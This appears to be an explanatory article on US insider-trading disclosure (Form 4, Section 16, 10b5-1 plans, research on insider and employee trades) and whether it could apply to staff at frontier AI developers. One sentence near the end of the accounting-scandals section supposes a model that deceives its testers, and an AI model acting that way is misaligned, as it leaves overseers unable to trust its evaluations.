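# Form 4 insider-transaction reports as a model for disclosing equity sales by staff at frontier AI developers

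## What is a Form 4, and who has to file one?

Form 4 is a short public report of a change in one person's holding of a company's shares. In the United States, the directors, policy-making officers and largest shareholders of a public company must file one within two business days of a trade, and anyone can look it up online. Should the same practice be extended to staff at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and could it be? These employees often hold a lot of equity in their employer. Some also learn about a model's abilities and faults well before the public does, so a record of who sold, how much and when might interest people besides investors.

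Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its directors and senior executives now file Form 4s. OpenAI is still private, so its staff don't file them, and outsiders mostly learn of their sales from the press.

### Equity, inside information and trading plans

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day the company granted the option. Someone who "exercises" the option pays that price and receives a share that may by then be worth far more. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share, which the company delivers once the employee has met certain conditions, usually working there for a further period. Options and RSUs usually vest in instalments, meaning the employee earns them gradually. The reporting rules for executives cover options and RSUs as well as shares, and the law firm Perkins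 Coie lists both among the "derivative securities" subject to the rules.

Material nonpublic information means facts that are not yet public and that a reasonable investor would consider important, such as next week's earnings or an unannounced merger. Federal law forbids people who owe a duty of trust to a company or its shareholders from trading on the basis of such facts, and the ban applies equally to junior engineers and chief executives. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, interprets "on the basis of" broadly. Under the standard in its *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), the phrase covers any trade made while the person was aware of the facts, even if the facts did not prompt the trade.

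Senior executives almost always have some inside information, which would make it hard for them ever to sell shares. They can still sell through a 10b5-1 plan, named after an SEC rule of 2000. This is a written plan, adopted when the executive has no inside information, that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future trades, gives a formula for them, or leaves the decisions to someone else who has no inside information. Suppose an executive signs a plan in March to sell 10,000 shares on the first trading day of every month from September, and learns in August that a big customer is leaving. The September sale can go ahead, and the plan gives the executive a defence against a charge of insider trading. The defence fails if the executive changed the amount, price or timing along the way, or signed the plan in bad faith.

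### Section 16 and the people it covers

The ban on insider trading applies to everyone at a company, but very few of them have to report their trades under a separate provision, Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Congress was concerned about executives who used what they knew to speculate by trading in and out of their own company's stock. Business Law Today's *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* quotes a description of the Act's aim as protecting the public from the "predatory operations" of directors, officers and principal stockholders.

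The current text of Section 16, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies once a company has a registered class of equity, meaning shares registered with the SEC under Section 12 of the same Act. A company must register a class of shares to list it on a stock exchange. In 1934 the duty covered only exchange-listed shares, but a 1964 amendment extended it to every registered class, including those that trade off an exchange. A company with no registered class has no Section 16 insiders, whatever its size.

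Directors, who are easy to identify, must file. So must anyone who beneficially owns more than 10% of a registered class of equity securities. The beneficial owner is whoever controls the votes or the investment decisions, regardless of whose name is on the account, so a holder cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a stake among several accounts.

It is harder to tell who counts as an officer. The SEC's definition covers the president, the principal financial officer, and the principal accounting officer or, if there is none, the controller. It also covers any vice-president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, such as sales or finance, and any other officer or person who performs a policy-making function for the company. Executives of a parent or subsidiary count too if they make policy for the company itself. The instructions to Form 3, which the SEC's *Holding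 Foreign Insiders Accountable Act Disclosure* (2026) reprints, add that "Title is not determinative". A bank may therefore have hundreds of vice-presidents who don't have to file because they make no policy, while someone with a modest title who does set policy has to file.

At an AI developer, the definition would probably cover a head of research who helps run the company. It would exclude researchers who train models and safety engineers who test them, however much they know. The SEC calculated that an average of 10.5 directors and officers file per US company, and a developer with several thousand employees could easily have no more filers than that.

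In practice, each company draws up its own list of officers, which the SEC can contest. *Who are your Section 16 officers?*, by the law firm Williams Mullen, describes a federal case in which the SEC challenged a company's conclusions about its officers and lost.

### Three forms, and some neighbours

A new insider files Form 3 to report everything they hold in the company, even if they hold nothing. It is due within ten days of the appointment or, when a company registers its shares for the first time, by the date the registration takes effect. The insider then reports each change in those holdings on Form 4. Form 5, due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, covers transactions that were exempt from quicker reporting or that the insider failed to report. By the SEC's count, insiders file about 186,000 Form 4s a year, compared with some 16,500 Form 3s and 5,900 Form 5s. A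 Form 4 takes about half an hour to prepare.

Each line on a Form 4 carries a letter for the type of transaction. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for the general public, explains the common ones:

- P is a purchase, on an exchange or from another person, and S a sale.
- A is a grant or award from the company.
- M is the exercise or conversion of an option or similar right that came from the company.
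- F means that the insider used some of the shares to pay the exercise price or a tax bill.
- D is a sale or transfer back to the company, and G is a gift.

The transaction codes matter to anyone reading the filings for signs of what insiders think, because a transaction coded A or F usually follows from the pay package, while one coded P or S normally involves a decision by the insider. The insider may have made that decision months earlier under a trading plan.

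Form 4 is easy to confuse with other filings. Form 144 is a notice of a *proposed* sale, which may never happen. People who control a company or are otherwise affiliated with it file one when they plan to sell more than a certain amount of restricted or "control" shares under an exemption called Rule 144. A Form 4, by contrast, reports completed purchases as well as sales, along with what the person still holds. Schedules 13D and 13G concern outside investors more than executives. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a registered class of voting shares files the long Schedule 13D if they may seek influence over the company, or the shorter 13G if they are passive.

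### From the tenth of the month to two business days

For most of its history, insider reporting was slow. Under the original rule, insiders had until the tenth day after the end of a month to report that month's trades, so a sale on 1 August could go unreported until 10 September. Option grants to executives and their sales of shares back to the company could take far longer to appear, because they went on the annual Form 5. A transaction early in one financial year might not be reported until well into the next.

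Congress shortened the deadline in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in July 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. From 29 August 2002, insiders had to report by the end of the second business day after the trade. When the SEC (2002) implemented the change, it also moved grants, sales back to the company and similar dealings from Form 5 to Form 4, because a fast deadline for market trades alone would have left a large gap. The Act also required electronic filing. The SEC must post each form online by the end of the next business day, and so must the company if it has a website. The forms have been machine-readable since 2003, which is one reason researchers have been able to study them in bulk.

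The SEC allowed two narrow exceptions, both for trades whose date the insider does not choose. One covers certain transfers inside employee benefit plans. The other covers 10b5-1 plans under which, for example, a broker sells whenever the price reaches a set level. For these plans, the two days run from when the broker tells the insider about the trade, or from the third business day after the trade if the broker takes longer, so the public waits about a week at most. A plan that specifies the trade dates gets no extension, because the insider knows in advance when the trades will happen.

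### Profits from a quick round trip

Section 16 does more than require disclosure. Under subsection (b), the company can recover any profit an insider makes by buying and selling its shares, in either order, less than six months apart. If the company does not sue within 60 days of a request, a shareholder may sue on its behalf within two years of the profit. Another subsection bars insiders from selling the company's shares short, which means selling shares they do not own.

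The recovery rule applies whether or not the insider had inside information or meant to profit, and the method of calculation favours the company. The leading case is a wartime appeal over trades by a president and a vice-president in their own company's stock. According to LexPlug's *Smolowe v. Delendo Corporation*, the court matched the lowest purchase price with the highest sale price in the period to maximise the recovery.

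That can be harsh. In an invented example, an officer buys 1,000 shares at $50 in January, sells them at $40 in February, buys 1,000 more at $30 in March and sells those at $35 in April, losing $5,000 overall. But the March purchase at $30 pairs with the February sale at $40, which yields a "profit" of $10,000. The officer owes the company that full amount, because the loss on the other pair does not offset it.

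This is also why insiders must report exact dates and prices on Form 4. Shareholders can use the filings to support a claim, so the reporting rule and the recovery rule reinforce each other.

### Changes since 2022

By the early 2020s the SEC suspected that some executives were abusing 10b5-1 plans. An executive could adopt several plans at once and later cancel the ones that inside information showed would be unprofitable, or adopt a plan and trade under it the same day. In December 2022 the SEC tightened the conditions. People who adopt a plan must now wait through a cooling-off period before the first trade, and directors and officers must certify when adopting a plan that they hold no inside information. The SEC also restricted overlapping plans and plans for a single trade.

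Two of the changes altered Form 4 itself, for filings from April 2023 onward. According to the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2023), a staff guide to the new rules, filers must tick a box if a reported trade took place under a 10b5-1 plan and give the date they adopted the plan. They must also report gifts of shares on Form 4 within two business days; previously, they could report them on the annual Form 5. NASPP, an association for people who run company stock plans, pointed out when the box was introduced that there is only one for the whole form. An insider who makes a planned sale and an unplanned one on the same day must therefore file two forms to mark them separately.

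Companies must also disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended a trading plan, how long the plan runs and how many shares it covers. They may leave out the prices, because the SEC agreed with several commenters that disclosing them could let other traders trade ahead of the executive's orders.

Since 18 March 2026, directors and officers of foreign companies with a registered class of equity securities have also had to file. This was the year's largest change, and the others were mostly administrative. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Approval for Insider Stock Ownership Form* (2026), the SEC asked in April for comment on renewing its approval to use Form 4, which is to become a common form shared with the Federal Reserve. PolicyRisk's *SEC Fixes Minor Wording in Foreign Insider Forms* records that corrections effective 1 June removed a stray quotation mark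 from one rule and a reference to a repealed statute from the forms.

Milbank's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026) describes a 5 May proposal to let companies publish reports every six months instead of every three. The proposal covers the company's own reports, not the insider's. But the quarterly notices about trading plans appear in the company's reports, so they would presumably come less often at companies that took up the option.

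### One filing, line by line

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, sold shares on Friday 27 November 2026. A principal financial officer is a Section 16 officer by definition, so Rao had to report the sale by the second business day after it, Tuesday 1 December. The report is dated that day and uses the SEC's standard form, *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026). An agent signed it under a power of attorney. The first of its two tables covers shares and has three lines.

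| Transaction | Code | Number of shares | Price per share | Shares and units held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise of options | M | 830,000 acquired | $1.299 | 2,846,100 |
| Sale | S | 564,000 sold | $90.0016 (average) | 2,282,100 |
| Sale | S | 266,000 sold | $91.8702 (average) | 2,016,100 |

The first line shows that Rao used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each, for about $1.08 million. The other two lines show sales of the same number of shares, the first for about $50.8 million and the second for about $24.4 million, or $75.2 million together. Rao therefore ended the day with as many shares and units as before, 2,016,100, but fewer options.

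Each sale took place in many small trades, and the form gives a weighted average price for each sale. According to the footnotes, prices ranged from $90.00 to $90.05 in the first sale and from $91.50 to $92.24 in the second. The first average is within a fifth of a cent of $90, which looks like the result of an order to sell at $90 or more, though nothing on the form confirms this. Rao has agreed to give the full breakdown of trades, on request, to the SEC's staff, Anthropic or any holder of Anthropic's securities.

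The second table covers options. Rao had 11,130,150 left after the exercise, and a trust that Rao controls held another 1.5 million. With the 2,016,100 shares and units included, the form shows a total of about 15.5 million before the trade, and Rao sold about 5.4% of that total.

That percentage depends on which holdings one counts. The main option was originally for 14 million shares. A quarter vested on 18 April 2025 and one forty-eighth has vested each month since, so roughly 9 million had vested by the day of the sale. Measured against vested options alone, including the trust's, the sale comes to nearly a tenth. According to a footnote, some of the 2,016,100 "shares" are RSUs, but it doesn't give the number, so a reader cannot work out how many shares Rao owned outright.

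Exercising an option at $1.299 and selling at $90 on the same day does not allow recovery under Section 16(b), because SEC rules exempt the ordinary exercise of an option that the company granted. The sales do count, so if Rao bought Anthropic shares on the market before late May 2027 for less than the November sale prices, the company could claim the difference.

The box for a 10b5-1 plan is blank, while the boxes that apply to Rao are marked with an X. No footnote gives the date Rao adopted a plan, which the rules would require if there were one. The sale therefore does not appear to have been made under a pre-arranged plan. Such a sale is lawful if the seller has no material nonpublic information at the time, but an outsider cannot attribute its timing to a schedule set months earlier.

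The form also doesn't show why Rao sold, because it has no space for a reason. The SEC notes that many investors treat insiders' trades as a guide to what insiders think of the company, but that insiders may sell for any number of reasons, such as needing cash or wanting to diversify. Rao's form would contain the same three lines whether Rao sold to pay a tax bill, to buy a house, to avoid keeping a fortune in one company, or because of a private worry about the next quarter.

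## Do insider filings reveal what insiders know?

Together, a few hundred thousand Form 4s can show whether prices tend to move in insiders' favour after they trade, a question finance researchers have studied since the 1960s. They mostly agree that purchases carry information about later prices. Sales are harder to interpret, but they matter most at an AI developer, because its staff receive shares and options as pay and have little reason to buy more.

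### Abnormal returns

A share's rise after an insider buys it is little evidence that the insider knew something if every other share rose too. Researchers therefore look at the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return expected from the market, or from similar shares, over the same period.

Suppose a director buys shares at $100 and the price is $112 six months later, a return of 12%. If the market rose 7%, the abnormal return is 5%. But if the company is small, its shares were cheap relative to its assets, and similar shares rose 9%, the abnormal return measured against those shares is only 3%. For a sale, a negative abnormal return is the good result for the seller. A director who sells at $100 before the price rises to $104, while the market rises 7%, has avoided an abnormal return of −3%.

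The choice of benchmark matters a lot because insiders tend to buy after a share price falls and sell after it rises, and they favour small, cheap companies, whose shares did well in the decades that the early studies covered. If the benchmark doesn't account for these habits, insiders will appear to have foresight when they merely bought a kind of share that was doing well anyway.

### Purchases and sales

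*Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) examines just over a million trades that insiders reported between 1975 and 1995 at companies on the main US exchanges. For each company, it calculates a net purchase ratio, which is the number of insider purchases minus the number of sales over six months, divided by the total number of trades. Eight purchases and two sales give a ratio of 0.6, and sales alone give −1. The paper ranks the companies by this ratio each April and tracks their subsequent returns.

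Lakonishok and Lee found that companies with heavy insider buying beat those with heavy insider selling by 7.8% over the next 12 months. The gap fell to 4.8% when they compared each company with others of similar size and valuation. It was widest among small companies and disappeared among the largest, which would include a listed frontier developer. The gap also came almost entirely from purchases. Companies whose managers had mostly sold did about as well over the following year as companies whose managers had not traded.

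*Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading* (Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser, 2003) measured what the insiders themselves earned, using 558,229 trades by officers and directors from January 1975 to May 1996. It modeled a fund that bought whatever insiders bought, on the same day and in the same proportions, and held each purchase for six months, because Section 16(b) lets the company recover insiders' profits on shares held for less time. A second modeled fund held the shares that insiders had sold.

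The purchase fund earned abnormal returns of more than 6% a year (0.52% to 0.68% a month, depending on the benchmark). About half of that came in the first month after a purchase. The sale fund's abnormal return was indistinguishable from zero, so on average insiders neither gained nor lost by selling when they did.

Jeng and colleagues also estimated how much outsiders lost to insiders. The insiders' advantage on a purchase was about 3.5% over six months, but insiders accounted for only about 0.03% of all buying. An outsider selling $10,000 of shares therefore lost an average of 10 cents to insiders. This estimate covers only reported trades, and insiders who trade illegally presumably don't report them.

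### Why sales are a weak signal

Lakonishok and Lee's explanation is that people sell for many reasons but buy mainly to make money. People may sell shares they expect to rise because they have a tax bill or want to diversify, and either reason might explain Rao's sale.

Pay in shares makes the imbalance worse. Jeng and colleagues point out that a share grant doesn't count as a market purchase, but an executive who later sells those shares makes a market sale. Their data contain 350,174 sales and 208,055 purchases, and the average sale was four times as large ($123,100 against $30,700). Over the two decades that Lakonishok and Lee studied, managers' yearly sales grew from $2.6 billion to $23.1 billion in 1995 dollars, mainly because companies were paying managers more in shares and options.

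A hypothetical example shows how sales for personal reasons weaken the signal. Suppose five of 100 insiders sell because they know of bad news, and 57 of the other 95 (60%) sell in the same year for personal reasons. Only five of the 62 sellers, or 8%, know of bad news, which is only slightly more than the 5% of all insiders who do. If instead five of the 100 buy because they know of good news, and only four others buy for any other reason, then five of the nine buyers, more than half, know something.

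### Timing, size and company

If ordinary sales make informed ones hard to spot, removing the ordinary sales should help. Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski (2012) tried this in *Decoding Inside Information*, using Form 4 data from 1986 to 2007. They reasoned that people who trade for personal reasons often do so on a schedule, such as every spring after a bonus, while inside information arrives at irregular times.

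Their rule looks only at the calendar. An insider must have traded in each of the past three years to be classified at all. Anyone who traded in the same month in all three years is a "routine" trader from then on, and everyone else is "opportunistic". Here is how the rule sorts three invented insiders:

| Insider | Trades in 2023 | Trades in 2024 | Trades in 2025 | Status from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
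| Ana | May | May, November | May | Routine |
| Ben | February | September | June | Opportunistic |
| Carla | None | March | March | Not classified |

If Ana sells unexpectedly in October 2026, the rule still treats that sale as routine. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran a second version that classifies trades instead of people, and the results were similar. In that version, only Ana's May trades are routine, and her October sale is opportunistic.

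Two real directors on the same board, under disguised names, illustrate the pattern. "Mr. Smith" sold shares every April, and the stock rose 3.2% in the month after his April 1997 sale. "Mr. Johnson" had no regular month for selling and sold in December 1997. In January the company admitted that it was still losing customers, and eight days later news broke that a state government was investigating it. The stock fell 12.6% in the month after Johnson's sale.

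Routine trades made up 55% of all trades in the sample and did not predict returns. Shares sold by opportunistic traders returned 0.78 percentage points less in the following month than other shares insiders had traded. Buying what the opportunistic traders bought and shorting what they sold would have earned an abnormal return of 0.82% a month. Unlike Lakonishok and Lee's result, this one held for large companies as well as small ones. More than half of the improvement came from sales.

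That is the best evidence that sales can be informative, but it has weaknesses. Only about a third of insider trades come from people with a long enough record to classify. Rao first sold on the market in November 2026, so the rule could not classify Rao before January 2029, and then only if Rao also trades in 2027 and 2028. Later researchers have also noticed that much of the gap between routine and opportunistic sales in the portfolio tests comes from shares doing unusually well after routine sales, which is hard to explain, and less from shares doing badly after opportunistic ones.

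The size of a trade relative to the insider's total holding is another clue. *Decoding Inside Information* cites Scott and Xu (2004), who found that trades predict returns better when measured this way. A house purchase is a less plausible explanation for selling 50% of a stake than for selling 5%.

Research on executives' option exercises is mixed. *Private Information, Earnings Manipulations, and Executive Stock Option Exercises* covers more than 1,200 companies from 1992 to 2001 and reports that abnormally large exercises came before disappointing earnings that surprised even professional analysts. *Executive Stock Option Exercises and Inside Information*, which looks at exercises more generally, finds little sign that executives used inside information to time them after May 1991, when a rule change let insiders sell the resulting shares at once. Perhaps only unusually large exercises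 are informative, in which case averaging across all exercises would hide the effect.

The third clue is whether several insiders sell at about the same time. Two or three insiders who sell in the same month are less likely to all have personal reasons than one who sells alone. Many older studies used filters based on this idea, such as counting a month as a "buy" only if at least three insiders bought and none sold. Jeng and colleagues, reviewing that work, found near-unanimous agreement that shares with concentrated insider selling went on to do worse than their benchmarks. Lakonishok and Lee found little of this effect when they used better benchmarks. Insiders may also sell together for reasons unrelated to what they know. Many companies allow their executives to trade only in the month or so after an earnings report, so sales cluster in that period. The same would happen when a lock-up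 ends or when a private company lets its staff sell during a short window.

### Faster filing and the market's response

The evidence so far concerns price changes over months. Under the old rules, when a trade could be more than a month old by the time it was reported, investors learned very little from the form on the day it appeared. In Lakonishok and Lee's data, the average abnormal return over the five days from filing was 0.13% for managers' purchases and −0.23% for their sales.

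The switch to a two-day deadline in August 2002 let researchers compare filings before and after the change. *SOX and Insider Trades* (Brochet, 2009) summarises one such comparison, published in the *Accounting Review* in 2010. It covered more than 50,000 filings, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Benefits without Cost* (Wiley Accounting Updates, 2010). LeCompte's digest for investors describes a similar comparison by Ashrafee Hossain, which used 42,794 filings from January 1996 to May 2009. The table gives the average abnormal return around the filing date in each study.

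| Study | Purchases, before | Purchases, after | Sales, before | Sales, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brochet (three days) | 0.59% | 1.89% | −0.28% | −0.11% |
| Hossain (two days) | 0.32% | 1.13% | −0.19% | −0.54% |

Both found that investors responded more than three times as strongly to purchases after the change. Their raw averages for sales disagree, with Brochet's moving towards zero. But after adjusting for pre-planned trades and the risk of lawsuits, Brochet too found a stronger negative response to sales under the new deadline. Adjusting for pre-planned trades makes sense because sales under a plan made months earlier add filings but no news. Even so, a fall of a tenth of a percent, or even half a percent, is well within a share's ordinary daily movement, so someone watching a single company would not notice it.

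The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also moved the forms online and raised the penalties for fraud, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Brochet found that insiders were less likely after 2002 to sell just before bad earnings news, so there was less hidden bad news for a sale to reveal.

*Insiders' Information Advantage*, by Contreras, Fidrmuc and Kozhan, found the same for insiders' trades after earnings announcements. Before the Act, insiders sold on advance knowledge of important facts, but the study found little evidence that they have done so since. Insiders still profit from selling, but by spotting when the market has temporarily overpriced the shares. FIU News' *Some kinds of insider trading are perfectly legal* (2026), an article about executives' trades around layoffs, gives a similar explanation, that insiders are simply better than outsiders at interpreting public information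 about their own company. On this view, an informative sale at an AI developer might mean only that the seller thinks the price is too high, an opinion that many outsiders could share and that need not rest on any secret.

### Selling before accounting scandals

The most direct tests of whether the filings could expose wrongdoing, rather than forecast prices, use restatements, in which a company admits that its published accounts were wrong. Agrawal and Cooper (2015), in *Insider trading before accounting scandals*, compared companies that had restated their earnings downward with similar companies that had not. The sample included 518 companies that restated between January 1997 and June 2002, a period that includes the Enron and WorldCom scandals, according to CFA Institute's digest of the study, *Insider Trading before Accounting Scandals* (2016).

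The method is known as difference-in-differences. Suppose top managers at restating companies sold an average of $2 million of shares a year before the false accounts began and $5 million a year while they lasted. At the comparison companies, sales rose from $2 million to $3 million over the same years. The first group's sales rose by $3 million and the second group's by $1 million, so the method links the extra $2 million to the misstatement. (These figures are invented.)

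At companies that later corrected false accounts, Agrawal and Cooper looked for extra selling by five groups: top management, top financial officers, all officers, directors, and holders of 10% or more of the shares. Over the full sample they found only weak evidence of it, and only among top management. The evidence was strong where managers had the most to lose by keeping their shares. According to the CFA Institute, this meant cases where the correction was large, where it turned a profit into a loss, or where the false figures had run for more than four quarters.

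The chief financial officers and controllers presumably knew the accounts best, but they did not sell abnormally, so an outsider who watched only them would have missed the pattern. The direction of causation is also unclear. Agrawal and Cooper think some managers inflated earnings to sell at a high price, while the CFA Institute's reviewer wondered whether managers had instead sold because they saw a restatement coming.

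Research by Nicole Thorne Jenkins, described in Vanderbilt University's *Insider Insight*, suggests another use for the filings. Many companies survive a restatement of their accounts, and Jenkins found that trades by a company and its managers before the restatement helped to show how the company would fare afterwards.

These studies begin with companies already known to have had false accounts and look back at who sold. A regulator or journalist sees the sales first and has to guess which ones matter. The rule used by Cohen and colleagues would have classed Kenneth Lay and Jeff Skilling of Enron as opportunistic traders. Over the whole sample, however, an insider with one standard deviation more opportunistic trades than usual had only an 8 in 10,000 chance of facing an SEC insider-trading investigation, up from 4 in 10,000. The SEC catches only some offenders, so the share who traded illegally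 must be higher, but the filings can at best suggest where to look.

Accounting fraud is also an unusually favourable test, because everyone involved knows that its exposure directly lowers the share price. The faults that worry people about AI may not have that effect. A safety engineer who finds that a model deceives its testers has a financial reason to sell shares only if the discovery seems likely to reduce the company's value. If the engineer expects the model to succeed commercially regardless, the finding could be alarming and leave no trace in anyone's trades. None of these studies tests whether trades reveal knowledge of that kind.

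### Do ordinary employees know something too?

Cohen and colleagues found that the most informative opportunistic trades came from insiders who lived in the same state as the company's headquarters and were not its chief executive, finance chief or chair. This finding comes from executive data, but it hints that extending Form 4 to rank-and-file staff could reveal useful information as well as add paperwork.

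Huddart and Lang studied staff further down the hierarchy in *Information distribution within firms* (2003), using private records of option exercises by more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. An employee who exercises early gives up the chance of a further gain, so many early exercises suggest that staff don't expect the price to rise much. After adjusting for other things that affect exercises, they found that shares returned 10% more in the six months after a month with few exercises than in the six months after a month with many. The decisions of fairly junior staff were at least as informative as those of senior staff. As Huddart told a reporter for CFO's *What's the Buzz* (2001), companies don't have to report such exercises to the market.

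Kasznik criticized the finding at once in a published response, *Discussion of Information Distribution within Firms*, objecting that Huddart and Lang had not identified the private information that employees were supposed to be using. It is surprising that junior staff should know as much as their bosses, and unless that information is identified, the pattern might have another cause. Researchers have since partly answered the objection by studying specific events. They report that rank-and-file staff often bought options on their employer's shares shortly before important company news.

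The largest test for ordinary employees concerns purchase plans, through which staff can put part of their pay into their employer's shares, usually at a 15% discount. An early version of the work, *Do non-executive employees have information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2010), used data on 411 large and mid-sized US companies with such plans from 2002 to 2007. Each June, Babenko and Sen sorted the companies into four groups by the fraction of the company's shares that staff had bought. Abnormal returns were 0.75% a month higher in the top group than in the bottom group. The published version, *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016), reports a gap of 10% over the following year. The gap was larger at companies that outsiders found hard to assess, a description that fits frontier developers well.

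The early version also reports that employees had bought less stock at companies that later restated their accounts. This is the nearest thing to evidence that staff sense wrongdoing, but the sample had only 46 restatements, and the link weakened when Babenko and Sen controlled for industry, size and other company features.

Take-up may predict returns only because companies with keen employee shareholders are better companies. About 80% of the variation in take-up was between companies rather than between years at the same company, which fits that explanation. Babenko and Sen replied that take-up predicted returns better at companies where it varied more from year to year, and they tested and rejected several other explanations, such as managers buying through the plans. They also acknowledged earlier studies in which employees' purchases of company shares for their retirement accounts did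 not predict returns. They attributed this to differences in the discounts and in how people treat retirement savings.

Babenko and Sen gave several reasons why staff trades might reveal more than executives' trades. A company has thousands of employees, so their personal motives for trading tend to cancel out in the total. Staff don't need to buy shares to look confident in public. And outsiders don't see the trades, so employees have less reason to hold back. That last reason is a problem for public disclosure, because staff who knew that journalists would read their forms might trade less, or only on a fixed schedule, and their trades would then reveal less.

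The evidence also supports publishing totals more clearly than publishing names. Huddart and Lang, like Babenko and Sen, added up the decisions of many employees. Neither pair showed that a single employee's sale is informative, and employees sell for the same personal reasons as executives. Babenko and Sen didn't need individual records, since they took the number of shares employees bought from the companies' annual reports.

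Some evidence supports looking at people a little below the top. Alpha Architect's *Insider Trading by Executives Below the Top* describes a study that used records of every share trade in Norway from 1997 to 2014. The study found large abnormal returns when executives below the top level of management bought their employer's shares. The same people did no better than average when they invested in other companies, even in the same industry, so they seem to have known something about their employer rather than being good investors in general. Again, though, these were purchases, not sales. Of the studies of ordinary employees, Huddart and Lang's comes closest to the situation at an AI developer, where staff decide when to turn options and shares into cash, but it covers only seven companies.

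Staff can also act on what they know by leaving, which outsiders can often see without any filing. *Employees and stock returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2018) used the CVs of public-company employees to track job changes. Departures of rank-and-file staff predicted abnormal returns, as well as higher costs and lower earnings that professional analysts repeatedly failed to forecast. These results came mainly from the departures of scientists, engineers and middle managers.

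## Does compulsory reporting deter misconduct?

People who must publish every trade may trade differently, or not at all. A reporting rule can work by detection, when someone reading the forms catches a wrongdoer, or by deterrence, when people refrain from misconduct because they expect to be caught. It can also make some kinds of misconduct impossible. For example, an executive can't backdate a document by a month if the regulator must receive it as soon as it is written.

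Deterrence is hard to measure because, as White (2020) points out in *Insider Trading*, no database contains the trades that a rule prevents. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where the reporting rule changed, or where it covered some insiders but not others in a similar position.

### Backdated option grants

An option's exercise price is usually the share price on the day of the grant, and backdating means choosing that day afterwards. Suppose a board decides on 28 June, with the shares at $50, to give its chief executive options on 100,000 shares. Someone finds that the price was $40 on 6 June and puts that date on the papers. The chief executive can now buy the shares at $40 instead of $50, saving $1 million if all the options are exercised.

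The accounts would show no cost, because accounting rules at the time let companies record no expense for options granted at the market price. In a 2003 complaint against the software company Peregrine Systems, the SEC alleged that this kind of look-back had led the company to understate its expenses by about $90 million.

If companies backdate grants to days when the share price was low, the price will, on average, have fallen before the grant date and will rise after it. Erik Lie noticed in 2005 that even the part of the return due to the overall market followed this pattern. Executives might know when their own company is about to do well, but they are unlikely to forecast the market that well.

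The two-day reporting deadline introduced in August 2002 allowed a test of whether prompt reporting deters backdating. In one sample of grants from 1992 to 2002, the average reporting delay had been 170 days. Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, compared 1,647 grants to chief executives at large companies in the 32 months before the change with 1,578 grants in the 27 months after it. They left out grants made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, since a company that always grants on the same date can't choose it with hindsight.

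In the earlier period, the shares' abnormal return averaged −5.6% over the 30 trading days up to the grant and 3.7% over the 30 days after it. Under the new deadline, the figures were −1.0% and 1.0%. The abnormal return on the day after the grant, when the rebound was sharpest, was almost 80% lower than in the earlier period.

Heron and Lie then sorted all the later grants, including those at smaller companies, by how quickly the executive filed the form. These are the average abnormal returns:

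| Form filed after the grant | Number of grants | 30 trading days up to the grant | 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | 0.27% |
| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | 1.85% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | 2.57% |
| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.14% | 7.31% |

Neither figure in the top row is statistically distinguishable from zero. Executives who waited longer had more past prices to choose from, and the pattern was stronger for them.

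The collapses of Enron and WorldCom shortly before the change may have made boards more careful. Heron and Lie accept that this could have contributed, but it wouldn't explain why the pattern among grants made after 2002 depends so closely on the filing delay. The evidence for smaller companies is weaker. Their shares still beat the benchmark by 3.9% in the 30 days after a grant under the new rule, and the study has no earlier figures for comparison.

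The two-day rule for reporting grants is probably the clearest evidence that a filing deadline can stop a particular abuse, in this case backdating. It is less clear that the rule worked by deterrence. About a fifth of the chief executives studied broke it, and the signs of backdating were strongest among the slowest filers, so the threat of punishment can't have worried everyone. The deadline seems to have worked mainly by shortening the period from which a company could pick a date. Heron and Lie therefore recommend requiring the report on the day of the grant or the day after, and enforcing that requirement.

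### Sales to the company

Until August 2002, executives who sold shares privately to their company could report the sale on the annual Form 5, so the public might not learn of it for about a year.

An executive with bad news had good reasons to sell shares privately to the company. A large sale on the exchange can push the price down while the seller is still selling, and investors would learn of it from the form within weeks. A private sale to the company avoided both problems. If the disappointing results came out in the summer, the price would fall before investors could read about the sale. The company, and so its remaining shareholders, would bear the loss.

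Cheng, Nagar and Rajan (2007), in *Insider Trades and Private Information*, found that late-disclosed sales at large companies preceded returns of −6% to −8% and annual earnings below analysts' forecasts. Earlier research had found that ordinary market sales, which insiders had to report sooner, predicted very little. At least some insiders with bad news therefore appear to have chosen the type of sale they could disclose later.

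The finding also complicates the case that executives' sales are uninformative, because researchers who looked only at promptly reported sales may have missed some of the better-informed sellers, who sold in ways that allowed later reporting. But it doesn't show whether those sellers kept their shares or sold in some other way once Congress required prompt reporting of those sales too. Selling shares to the employer remains common in private companies, as in OpenAI's 2026 buyback, where no Form 4 deadline applied.

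### Insiders at foreign companies

For decades the SEC exempted foreign private issuers, broadly companies based abroad that qualify for lighter US rules, from Section 16. Their executives filed no Form 4s, even if the companies' shares traded in New York beside those of American competitors. During the pandemic, share sales by executives at Pfizer and Moderna drew a lot of criticism, which executives at the British company AstraZeneca largely escaped.

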